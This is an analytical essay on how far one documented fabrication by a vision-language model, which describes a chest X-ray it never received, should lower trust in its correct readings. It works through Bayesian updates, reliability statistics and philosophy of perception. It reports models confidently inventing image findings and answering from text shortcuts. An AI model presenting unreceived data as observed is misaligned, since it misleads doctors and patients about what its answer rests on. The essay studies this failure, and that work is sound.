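# Whether one documented fabrication should change trust in a model's correct outputs

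## The question and the terms it needs

AI models answer questions about photographs, medical scans, spreadsheets and the results of programs they have run. Sometimes the photograph or result never reaches the model, and the model describes it anyway, as confidently as when it has the material. A fabrication is an output that presents something as observed or done when the model never received it or never did it. The same model may have a long record of good answers, so people who find a fabrication have to decide whether it should change how far they trust those answers. Work on this question draws on probability theory, the philosophy of knowledge, experiments on the models and research into how people trust machines.

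A doctor uploads a chest X-ray to a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and produces text, and asks whether anything looks abnormal. The upload fails without an error message. The model receives only the question, but replies that a hazy area in the lower right lung indicates pneumonia. The doctor discovers the failure later that day. Before this, the model had read dozens of successfully uploaded X-rays, and a radiologist had agreed with every reading. How, if at all, should the fabricated reading change the doctor's trust in those earlier readings and in the one the doctor will ask for tomorrow?

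In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked models for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray but attached no image. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named pneumonia in 7 of 100 runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 declined every time. Vohra notes that, besides a failed upload, an image may be missing because a retrieval system returns no file, a health record links to the patient without the scan, or an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) passes along only a description of the patient.

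A vision-language model can produce such an answer because the picture is only one of its inputs. Developers commonly build these models by adding a component to a large language model, which has learned the patterns of a vast amount of text. The component turns the picture into numbers, and the language model processes them together with the words of the question. Without the picture, the model can still use the question about a chest X-ray and what it learned in training about how chest X-ray reports usually read. A test that withholds or blanks the data puts the model in the input-absent condition. In the input-present condition, which is the ordinary one, the model receives the data. The doctor has seen a failure in the input-absent condition and wants to know what it implies about the input-present condition.

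### Fabrication, hallucination and confabulation

"Hallucination" is the more familiar word, and its meaning has drifted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. Later writers often used it for false statements about the world.

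Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to that last extension. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, and use "factuality" for whether the output is true. In one of their examples, a document wrongly places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" names the real host city but hallucinates, because its answer is inconsistent with the document.

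Usage is unsettled, but the most convenient definition of hallucination is the broadest, which covers any unsupported or false output, including a misreading of data that is present. If a model is given an X-ray and mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, that is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because in a fabrication the model has no data to misread. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the word "mirage" for fabrications about missing images because, in their view, the model has invented the input itself and not just some detail of it.

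"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a patient with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for 30 years. Asked how he could already have four children, he said, falsely, that they were adopted. He had no reliable memories to draw on, and he filled the gap with something plausible without meaning to deceive.

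The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has adopted the word "confabulation" for AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as the production of confidently stated but false content, and lists "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for it. It also notes a complaint that those two names attribute human characteristics to software. The complaint is fair, and none of these words should suggest that a model sees, believes or intends anything.

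NIST's wording doesn't suit the doctor's purposes because it makes falsity part of the definition. If the patient whose X-ray went missing does have pneumonia, the model's diagnosis is true and no longer counts as a confabulation, even though the model produced it in exactly the same way. Philosophers of memory have met the same problem. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that a single confabulatory process can produce a true memory or a false one, so falsity cannot define confabulation. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, gives the example of a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer, and who did have it, though no doctor ever detected it.

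These philosophers disagree about what should replace falsity. Bortolotti favors a lack of supporting evidence, and Michaelian an unreliable process. Bernecker favors a faulty causal history, in which the apparent memory does not depend in the right way on the earlier experience, so the person could have "remembered" the same thing had the past been different. Bernecker's proposal applies best to AI models, because an experimenter can change a model's input and see whether the answer changes.

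### True answers and grounded answers

An answer is grounded if it depends on the supplied data and would change if the relevant part of the data changed. For example, if a model's report of pneumonia is grounded in an X-ray, the model should stop reporting pneumonia when given an X-ray that shows clear lungs. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses a looser standard, under which a model relies on vision if its prediction changes when testers remove the image or make it uninformative. An answer could pass that test and still depend on the wrong part of the image, such as a hospital's label in the corner.

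An answer can be true but ungrounded, or grounded but false. If the patient with the missing X-ray happens to have pneumonia, the model's answer is true but ungrounded. The model may not have guessed blindly, since the doctor's question might have mentioned a fever and a cough. The wording of a question, combined with general medical knowledge, can provide a text shortcut, which is a way to reach the answer without using the supplied data. If the X-ray is supplied and the model reports pneumonia in response to a real shadow in the lung, but the shadow is a tumor, the answer is grounded but false. A human radiologist might have made the same mistake.

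A model can take a text shortcut even when the X-ray is attached, and if the answer is right, the doctor can't tell from the screen whether the model read the image. A benchmark may not reveal this either. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to score and compare models, usually by counting right answers. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that a model can score well by answering from the finding that the question names. To learn more, researchers have to alter the picture and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each stage between input and output.

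### What a fabrication might change

When the doctor accepts a reading, they usually hold three beliefs that few users would spell out: that the answer is true, that it is based on the X-ray, and that the model received the X-ray at all. An answer can't be based on an X-ray the model never received, so any doubt about arrival is also a doubt about grounding. But a model can receive an X-ray and not use it. An answer can also be true when the X-ray went unused or never arrived, as with the lucky diagnosis of pneumonia.

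The fabrication most directly affects the belief that the data arrived. Before it, the doctor might reasonably have taken a detailed description of the lungs as a sign that the upload had worked. That inference is now much weaker, because the model has produced an equally detailed description without an X-ray.

*Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a well-known example from Alvin Goldman. A man drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. He happens to glance at one of the few real ones and thinks, correctly, that it is a barn. It seems wrong to say that he knows this, since he would have thought the same in front of a fake. A doctor who has no separate way of confirming uploads is in a similar position, even when the model's reading is right. Confirming that the file arrived is easy and removes the doubt about arrival,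 but any doubt about whether the model used the file remains.

Doubt about grounding has a less direct effect on the belief that the answer is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who sees a widget that looks blue and then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may well be blue, but the person has lost much of the reason for thinking so. Similarly, learning that a reading did not depend on the X-ray would not show that the patient is healthy, but it would leave the doctor with only the symptoms and medical history as evidence. The doctor learns less from a single fabrication, because it happened on a different occasion, when there was no X-ray to use. People can reasonably disagree about how much it shows about occasions when there was one.

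### Trust and reliance

Trust concerns the system, not only a particular answer. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as acting on the machine's output. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes what a person intends to do, but circumstances also affect what the person does. A drop in trust therefore need not produce an equal drop in reliance. For example, a doctor who trusts the model might have no time to consult it, while another who distrusts it might follow its reading anyway because no radiologist is on duty.

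Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. In the X-ray case, the model may deserve almost no trust when the picture is missing and a great deal when it is there. If so, one overall level of trust would be wrong in both situations. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to a particular component or function of a system. A doctor with highly specific trust could become wary of failed uploads and still trust the readings of attached X-rays. Whether that trust would also be well calibrated depends on whether the fault is confined to missing pictures.

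### Checked and unchecked answers

"Correct outputs" can mean answers that someone has confirmed, or answers that are correct but that nobody has confirmed yet.

The radiologist's confirmed readings belong to the former group. If the radiologist examined those X-rays independently and the examination settled the matter, the fabrication cannot lower belief in the readings, because that belief no longer depends on the model. In the notation of probability,

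P(true | check, fabrication) = P(true | check).

The check has to be independent. A radiologist who only read the model's report and found it plausible has not checked it, and asking the same model the same question again is a weak check.

Real checks are fallible, so the model's reliability still matters a little after a check. Suppose a radiologist checks the model's answer to a yes-or-no question. The radiologist is right 95% of the time whatever the true answer is, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the model's. If the doctor starts out 90% confident in the model's reading, the radiologist's agreement raises that to 99.4%. If the fabrication has cut the doctor's starting confidence to 80%, agreement raises it to 98.7%, so the ten-point loss shrinks to less than one point.

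The fabrication can change how useful the confirmed readings are for predicting the accuracy of later ones. The radiologist established that the confirmed readings were true, but this does not show that they were grounded. If the model reached many of them through text shortcuts, its record may overstate how well it will do with a patient whose symptoms are misleading.

Tomorrow's X-ray is the harder case. The doctor cannot consider only the correct readings, because the doctor needs to know how far to trust the model in order to judge which readings are correct. The doctor has a new reading, confirmation that the file arrived, the model's record and one documented fabrication. The question is how much that fabrication should lower the probability that the new reading is true, and the probability that the model based it on the X-ray.

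## What one fabrication shows, worked out in probabilities

The doctor with the failed upload has one observation and wants to draw a conclusion about how the model works. Bayes' rule is the basic rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is simplest to apply in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under another. When the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even if the evidence is alarming.

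### Whether the model uses the image

The doctor's model might work in one of two ways. Under the grounded hypothesis (G), it uses the image when it has one. Under the shortcut hypothesis (S), it answers from the text of the question whether or not it has an image. Suppose the doctor was 90% confident in G before the failed upload, and that under S the model fabricates 95% of the time when the image is missing, since losing an image it doesn't use should make little difference to its answer.

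The doctor still needs to know how often a model that uses images fabricates when it has none. If the rate is 60%, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.95, or about 0.63, and the odds of G fall from 9 to about 5.7, a probability of about 0.85. If the rate is 5%, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, and the odds fall to about 0.47, a probability of about 0.32. Depending on this rate, the same fabrication can leave the doctor almost as confident as before or lead the doctor to conclude that the model probably ignores its images.

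To see what this means for tomorrow's reading, suppose the model reads attached X-rays correctly 90% of the time under G and 60% of the time under S. Then

expected accuracy = 0.9 × P(G) + 0.6 × P(S)

Before the fabrication this comes to 87%. Afterwards it depends on the same unknown rate:

| How often a grounded model fabricates when the image is missing | P(G) after one fabrication | Expected accuracy on attached X-rays |
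|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 87.0% |
| 60% | 0.85 | 85.5% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 82.2% |
| 5% | 0.32 | 69.6% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 62.6% |

The more often grounded models fabricate, the less a fabrication counts against grounding, because a behavior that grounded and ungrounded models share cannot help anyone tell them apart.

It is hard to say which row is closest to the truth. Asadi and colleagues measured average rates above 60% in the leading models they tested, but nobody knew in advance which of those models were grounded, so the figure can't be taken as the rate for grounded models, which is what the table uses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a reason to expect a high rate even in grounded models. It argues that the usual training objective never covers how to respond to a missing or irrelevant image, so nothing in training discourages the model from answering as if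 it had inferred the image from the question.

The same paper describes a training method that teaches models to decline. Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, the method cut the rate of fabricated answers to blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. Whether a fabrication should lower trust much more when the model has had this training depends on what the training does under S. A model could learn to decline blank inputs while still answering every other question from the text, because detecting that an image is missing is a different ability from using one that is present. If training brought the fabrication rate down to 5% under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the doctor should stay at 90%. The 95% figure for S is therefore as much an assumption as the figures for G.

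Anyone who treats a fabrication as evidence against grounding must also treat a refusal as evidence for it. If grounded models decline to read the missing X-ray 40% of the time, and models that use shortcuts decline 5% of the time, a refusal would have raised the odds of G eightfold, to a probability of 98.6%.

Each confirmed reading of an attached X-ray also changes the odds of G. On the figures above, it multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Eight in a row would raise the probability of G from 0.32 back above 0.90. But this assumes that a text shortcut is much less accurate than reading the image on these cases. On routine cases, where the doctor's description of the symptoms nearly gives away the answer, reading the image might be 95% accurate and the shortcut 90%. Each correct reading would then multiply the odds by less than 1.06, and returning to 0.90 would take 55 of them. This is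 why the doctor's dozens of confirmed readings may justify a starting confidence of only 90%. The doctor would learn more from the model's readings for a few patients whose symptoms point to the wrong disease.

G and S are also probably simpler than real models. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the use of visual information may vary by case and by field. A model might use the image to find a broken rib but rely on a shortcut to diagnose pneumonia. The doctor would then need a separate estimate for each kind of question, and a fabricated pneumonia finding would mainly affect the estimate for pneumonia.

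### Whether the image arrived

Suppose 2% of the doctor's uploads fail without an error message, and the model always describes an image that does arrive. If f is the share of missing images that the model describes anyway, the probability that a given description rests on no image is

(0.02 × f) / (0.02 × f + 0.98)

Suppose a clinic uploads 10,000 X-rays and 200 fail to arrive. A model that describes missing images 60% of the time would give the doctor invented descriptions of 120 of them, or 1.2% of all uploads. A model that does so 1% of the time would give the doctor 2, or 0.02%.

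A single fabrication is strong evidence about which kind of model the doctor has. Suppose the doctor was 90% sure that the model describes only 1% of missing images, and 10% sure that it describes 60% of them. A fabrication is 60 times as probable from the second kind of model, so the doctor should now be 87% sure of having that kind. The doctor can become far more worried about whether an image arrived while hardly changing the estimate of grounding.

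That worry matters more when images go missing more often. If 20% of uploads failed instead of 2%, 13% of the 60% model's descriptions would be written without an image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), which tests software that screens images before they reach a model, makes the same point about published scores. It uses "mirage rate" unusually, to mean the share of all inputs that are bad (blank or unrelated to the question) and that the software lets through. In its test set, 75% of inputs were bad. Software that let through 12% of bad inputs would score 9% there, but 0.24% in a clinic where only 2% of inputs are bad.

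If the doctor had assumed that uploads never fail silently, one such failure also disproves that assumption, and a network fault may have affected other X-rays sent the same day. For any X-ray that the doctor has confirmed arrived, only the estimate of G matters.

### Estimating a failure rate

A doctor might simply estimate how often the model is right, without speculating about how it works. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the textbook method for this, the beta-binomial model. The language model's true success rate is unknown, so the doctor spreads belief over all the possible rates from 0 to 1. A standard way to describe that belief is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a / (a + b). Here a and b act like counts of past successes and failures,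 so each new success adds one to a and each new failure adds one to b.

Suppose a user starts out considering every success rate equally likely, then sees 18 successes and no failures. Their belief about the success rate is now Beta(19, 1), which has an average of 0.95. One failure turns it into Beta(19, 2) and lowers the average to 19 / 21, or 0.905. Beta(190, 10) also has an average of 0.95 but represents about ten times as much experience. One failure turns it into Beta(190, 11), with an average of 0.945. The same failure therefore lowers the less experienced user's average by four and a half percentage points and the more experienced user's by half a point. Both users need 19 further successes to get back to 0.95.

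The effect is larger for someone who needs a long run without errors. Using the formula that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give for future reliability, the less experienced user's probability that the next 20 answers will all be right falls by half, from 49% to 24%. For the more experienced user it falls from 38% to 34%. (The inexperienced user starts higher because Beta(19, 1) leaves more room for the possibility that the model is nearly perfect.)

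Engineers who certify safety-critical software face a stricter version of this problem. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The goal was to be 99% sure that the program would fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Starting from a belief that every failure rate is equally likely, they calculate that 4,602 tests without a failure would be enough. With one failure, the total rises to 6,635. The program must then pass another 6,634 tests if it failed on the first, but only 2,033 more if it failed on the 4,602nd. An early failure is worse because there are fewer successes to weigh against it. A doctor with a few dozen confirmed readings is still at an early stage.

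These results depend heavily on the starting distribution, and people seldom have good grounds for a precise one. One response is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then use the distribution that gives the worst result among those that fit these beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compare this with the ordinary method. Suppose an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. The ordinary method requires 4,602 tests if none fails and 9,229 if one does. One of their conservative versions requires 46,861 tests if none fails and 52,320 if one does.

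When an assessor states few prior beliefs, one failure can prevent a conservative assessment from ever finding a program reliable. An assessor might give a program a 90% chance of being free of faults but say nothing about how bad it would be otherwise. A failure rules out the fault-free case. The worst remaining possibility is a program that fails almost every time, and no number of later successes can then establish that it is reliable. Salako and Muhammad answer the objection that this is too cautious by noting that the evidence was never strong enough to exclude the bad case. The doctor would be in this position if the only reason for trusting the model were that it had never been wrong. Few people need to be so cautious about a model whose work they can check, but the result shows that a previously perfect record supports little by itself after one failure.

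### Conditions of use

All of these methods treat the tests as random draws from the conditions in which people will use the system. Software engineers describe those conditions with an operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For the doctor's model, a simple profile would be that 98% of questions come with an image and 2% without one. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, explains that engineers developed the idea to test software under realistic conditions and obtain measurements that reflect real use.

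Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can run well at one site and badly at another. They add that no method existed at the time for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

The doctor should therefore count the fabrication in a separate record for missing images, not in the record for attached X-rays. The record for attached X-rays might justify Beta(19, 1), and that should not change, because the model has not failed on an attached X-ray. If the doctor started the missing-image record with no opinion, at Beta(1, 1), one failure lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.33.

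The two records still combine into an overall rate. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, write a system's failure rate as an average over the classes of demand, weighted by how often each class occurs. If the model misreads 10% of attached X-rays and fabricates readings for 60% of missing ones, the doctor's overall failure rate is

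0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.11

If the model fabricated only 1% of the time, the rate would be 0.098. The overall rate applies to someone who cannot tell whether an upload worked, while the 10% rate for attached images applies to someone who confirms every upload. The failed upload happened in the doctor's actual use of the model, whereas a researcher who deliberately withholds images is testing conditions that may hardly ever occur in the doctor's work.

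Bishop and Povyakalo also show how much a neglected class can matter, using the example of a system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure. Only 6 of those tests cover one rare kind of demand. If real use matches the tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rare kind makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, the engineer can claim only that the rate is below about 40 in 1,000. Another 300 successful tests of the rare kind would lower that limit to about 2 in 1,000. The doctor's record of attached X-rays contains no tests with the image missing, so even a very long record would have placed no limit on how often the model fabricates when the image is missing.

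The methods also usually assume that the tests are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their approach to tasks that each begin in a new session, without memory of earlier ones. A doctor who continues the same conversation after a fabrication breaks that assumption, because the model processes its own invented description along with the next question. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where one outcome may affect the next. Salako and Muhammad cite later studies in which small departures from independence strongly affected the results.

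### How one condition can inform another

Separate records for the two conditions may not be enough, because the same model produces the answers in both, and whatever makes it fabricate might also make it misread. Hierarchical statistical models let evidence from one condition inform the estimate for the other without treating the two as the same.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes code in Python and C++. Each language has its own success rate, but the two rates come from a shared distribution with an average, μ, and a strength, ν:

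success rate in each language ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

A failure in Python lowers the estimate for Python directly. It also lowers the estimate of μ, which in turn lowers the estimate for C++. The larger ν is, the closer together the rates must lie, and the more a failure in one language affects the estimates for the others. If a language has plenty of its own data, failures in other languages barely change its estimate.

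The paper treats coding and legal work differently, modeling them as independent on the view that they draw on largely separate skills. A failure in one therefore leaves the estimate for the other unchanged. The paper presents this as a modeling choice that depends on what the assessor knows, and the doctor can't settle that choice by calculation. Answering with an image and answering without one might be as closely related as Python and C++, or as distant as coding and law.

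A simpler formula shows what is at stake. Before the failed upload, the doctor is uncertain about two rates: how often the model handles missing images properly and how often it reads attached ones correctly. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rates in the doctor's beliefs, and suppose the relationship between them is roughly a straight line. Then

change in expected accuracy with images = ρ × (σ₁ / σ₀) × change in expected performance without images

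where σ₁ is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the doctor's uncertainty about accuracy with images, and σ₀ is the same for performance without them. Suppose the doctor expects 90% accuracy on attached X-rays, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the fabrication lowers the estimate of performance without images by one standard deviation. If ρ is 0.8, expected accuracy on attached X-rays falls by 4 points, to 86%. If ρ is 0.2, it falls by 1 point, to 89%. If ρ is 0, it does not move.

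The comparison of G and S is a simple hierarchical model. One hidden fact, whether the model uses images, determines both how often it fabricates and how often it reads correctly. Although the two rates are therefore completely linked, the update can still be small, because a fabrication may be only weak evidence about the hidden fact.

The correlation also doesn't have to be positive. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that models trained to decline also declined some questions about good images. Someone who counts a needless refusal as a failure could find that the models with the fewest fabrications do worse in ordinary use. The doctor can't estimate the correlation from one mistake by one model. Estimating it requires testing many models in both conditions, or a good understanding of what causes the fabrications.

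### Judging a source by what it reports

So far the doctor has always known the outcome, because either a radiologist confirmed the reading or the upload turned out to have failed. But nobody checks most readings, so the doctor can only judge how plausible the answer is. Philosophers have studied this situation for human witnesses. If a stranger makes a surprising claim, it seems reasonable to believe the claim a little more and trust the stranger a little less. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models that express this intuition mathematically.

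Bovens and Hartmann, whose model dates from 2003, assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the truth. Suppose the source reports that the patient has pneumonia. Let h be the listener's initial probability of pneumonia, r the initial probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that a randomizer would report pneumonia. After the report,

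probability that the source is reliable = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

probability of pneumonia = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

If the doctor starts with a 0.3 probability of pneumonia (h), 0.8 trust in the source (r), and a 0.5 probability that a randomizer would report pneumonia (a), the report raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.79 and lowers trust in the source to 0.71. If h had been 0.7, trust would have risen to 0.85. In this model, a report raises trust in its source when the listener's prior probability for the claim is higher than the probability that a randomizer would report it.

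The formula gives odd results for a documented fabrication. If the doctor later learns that the patient does not have pneumonia, h becomes 0 and trust falls to 0, because a perfectly reliable source never makes a mistake. If the doctor learns that the patient does have pneumonia, h becomes 1 and trust rises from 0.80 to 0.89, even though the source never had an X-ray to read. The formula accounts for whether a report is true but not whether it is grounded, so a fabrication that happens to be true raises trust in the source.

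Merdes and colleagues discuss an extension that partly fixes this. They distinguish a doctor who tells a patient "you have this disease" from one who passes on a blood test result that is evidence of the disease. With the second doctor, the listener's concern is whether the source has passed on the evidence faithfully. Bovens and Hartmann's framework can represent this with an extra step between the disease and the report. A fabricated hazy area would then count against the source if the real X-ray shows clear lungs, even if the patient has pneumonia. But it would still count in the source's favor if the real X-ray happens to show the same hazy area. To avoid that, the listener has to take into account that no X-ray arrived, as in the comparison of G and S.

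Olsson's 2011 model allows degrees of reliability. The listener assigns probabilities to every level of reliability, from always wrong to always right. If the listener starts with Beta(2, 1), which has an average of 0.67, an unchecked report of pneumonia lowers average trust to 0.62 and raises the probability of pneumonia from h = 0.3 to 0.46. If the listener knows for certain that a report was wrong, the calculation becomes the beta-binomial one, and Beta(2, 1) changes to Beta(2, 2), which has an average of 0.50. One mistake lowers trust substantially because the source has such a short record, but it no longer destroys trust altogether.

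Merdes and colleagues ran simulations to test whether this kind of updating makes people's beliefs more accurate. Each simulated listener received ten reports on one claim from a source of unknown reliability and revised both trust and belief after every report. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of source reliability and background frequency of true claims. When the listeners started with no information about the claim, those who revised their trust were barely more accurate than a listener who kept trust fixed at 0.66. None of them could recognize a consistently wrong source, because they began with mild trust and took its consistency as a sign of reliability.

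There is also an objection in principle to updating after each report and then starting afresh from the new values: the final beliefs depend on the order of the reports, which is hard to defend as rational. The listener can avoid this by considering all the reports together, but then only the initial level of trust, not the later revisions to it, affects the final belief in the claim. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the problem when the listener has no record of checked reports to learn from. Henderson and Gebharter point out in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that two people who follow Bayes' rule can move further apart on the same evidence if they began with different views of the source.

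These objections apply to the common habit of trusting an AI model more when its unchecked answers sound right. Experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch support Bovens and Hartmann's model as an account of how people revise their trust, but a user who revises it this way has learned mostly about their own expectations, because a fabrication can also sound right. Ten readings that a radiologist has checked independently are a better basis for trust than a hundred that merely seemed plausible.

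### How the fabrication came to light

The calculations with G and S assumed that the doctor saw a fabrication the first time an image was missing. Many people instead learn of fabrications from a screenshot that someone chose to publish. Suppose the person who posted it tried 100 prompts with missing images and published one fabrication. A grounded model that fabricates 5% of the time has a 99.4% probability of doing so at least once in 100 independent attempts. A model that uses shortcuts and fabricates 95% of the time is virtually certain to. The likelihood ratio is therefore almost exactly 1, and P(G) stays at about 0.90, whereas the same fabrication on a first attempt would have lowered it to 0.32.

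With a longer search, even a very rare failure will turn up. A model that fabricates once in 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000. Littlewood and Wright describe the reverse problem in safety testing. If engineers keep repeating the same test on a program and ignore its earlier failures, it will eventually pass, whatever its true failure rate. In both cases, an observer who sees only the chosen result learns very little about how often it occurs.

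The remedy is to use the full count. If the searcher reports that 99 of the 100 prompts produced a refusal, that is overwhelming evidence for the model with the 5% rate over the one with the 95% rate. Vohra's experiment is informative because it reports that GPT-5.4 named pneumonia in 7 of 100 runs. A screenshot of one of those 7 runs would not have been informative. Even a full count cannot show that the model uses its images, because a model that relies on shortcuts may have learned to decline when no image is attached.

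A search can also select for unusual prompts. Someone who tries thousands of wordings may find one that reliably produces fabrications, but if doctors never phrase their questions that way, that wording has almost no weight in their operational profile. The finding would still matter to a developer who wants to know what the model can do.

Selection can also make fabrications look rarer than they are. A fabrication is recorded only if someone notices it, and Asadi and colleagues stress that models describe a missing image without any sign that it is missing. If doctors notice only one such failure in ten, they should expect to document about one case for every ten that occur. A fabrication that the doctor found by chance in ordinary work may therefore mean that others went unnoticed, which is a reason to check whether the earlier X-rays reached the model.

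## Two arguments for distrusting the correct answers too

The calculations with G and S depend on how often a model that does use its images fabricates when it has none, and nobody has that figure. Two arguments would make it unnecessary. The common-process argument is that fabricated descriptions resemble real ones, so the model must produce both without using data. The character argument is that the fabrication is dishonest, and a dishonest source deserves no trust even when it happens to be right.

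### The common-process argument

Applied to the doctor's model, the argument runs as follows:

1. The description of the missing X-ray looks just like the descriptions of X-rays that arrived.
2. Outputs that look alike come from the same process.
3. The process behind the description of the missing X-ray used no image.
4. Therefore, the process behind the correct readings used no image either.

The third premise is true by definition, since the X-ray never reached the model. Good evidence supports the first. Asadi and colleagues compared the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without images and found "no noticeable differences". This finding applies to descriptions read one at a time. A large batch might look different, because the invented diagnoses leaned toward disease, and a clinic that mostly scans healthy people could notice that too many patients were being diagnosed.

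The weak point is the second premise. Asadi and colleagues come close to relying on it. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it wrote explanations comparable to those of much larger models that accept images. They think this casts doubt on the visual reasoning of current models in general, but it shows only that a model can write such an explanation without an image. A student who copies the answers to a math assignment may hand in the same page as a student who worked them out, but that doesn't show that both students copied.

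### The same inference in the philosophy of perception

Philosophers have long debated a similar inference about human experience, called the argument from hallucination. Someone having a perfect hallucination of an apple isn't aware of any real apple, but can't tell the experience apart from seeing one. If experiences that a person can't tell apart are always of the same kind, then someone who does see an apple isn't directly aware of it either. Perception ordinarily seems to be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* calls "openness to the world", and the argument threatens that idea.

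Disjunctivists deny that indistinguishable experiences must be of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) traces their position to J. M. Hinton's work from 1967 and 1973. Hinton proposed that "I seem to see a flash of light" means only that either I see a flash or I am having the illusion of one. It doesn't report a further event common to both cases. One objection is that people could not confuse the two unless they had something in common. Hinton replied that they might only *seem* to have something in common. Similarly, the doctor can agree that two descriptions read alike without accepting that the model produced them in the same way.

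Hinton's proposal doesn't prove that there is no common element. Paul Snowdon pointed out that "she wrote down either 2 or an odd prime number" is equivalent to "she wrote down a prime number", and being prime is a feature that 2 and 3 share. An either-or statement can therefore be true because of a common feature that it doesn't mention.

M. G. F. Martin's version applies more directly to AI models. Martin argues that people who move from "I can't tell these experiences apart" to "these experiences have the same properties" have to assume that introspection would reveal any missing property. He considers this a large claim about introspection and thinks that those who make it should have to defend it. The common-process argument needs a similar assumption, that any difference in how the model produced two descriptions would show in the text. That is hard to believe of a language model, because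 developers train it to write text that resembles descriptions of images, and it can learn to do so in more than one way.

John McDowell describes a "tempting" argument about evidence. A person can't tell a perfect hallucination from a perception, so the difference between them supposedly lies outside the person's point of view. Nothing outside that point of view can improve a person's grounds for belief, so someone who sees an apple has no better grounds for believing in it than someone who hallucinates one. McDowell rejects the first inference. When someone sees an apple, its presence is itself apparent to them, so the difference is not wholly outside their point of view. Other philosophers grant that the difference is outside it but reply that it can still affect what the person is justified in believing. On Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory, for example, beliefs get their justification from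 the reliability of the process that forms them.

The doctor doesn't have to settle this dispute. Philosophers who think that seeing and hallucinating are the same kind of experience can still accept that a real apple caused one and not the other. Likewise, two descriptions could match word for word even though an X-ray helped cause only one of them. Unlike someone relying on introspection, the doctor can also check an upload log, which may show whether the file arrived, and researchers can look for differences in a model's activations with and without the X-ray. The philosophical replies allow for such differences but can't establish that the doctor's model has them.

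### What counts as the same process

The common-process argument also relies on an ambiguity in the word "process". Epistemologists call a similar difficulty the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against theories like Goldman's in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Each belief comes from many types of process at once, some broad and some narrow, and these types can differ in reliability. A theory that ties justification to the reliability of the process has to specify which type counts.

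Tomorrow's reading can be classed as an answer from this model, an answer about an X-ray or, if the upload works, an answer about an attached X-ray. In the earlier example, the model's success rate was 90% on attached X-rays, 40% on missing ones and 89% on all questions together. All three figures are correct for this model, and the doctor has to decide which one applies to tomorrow's reading.

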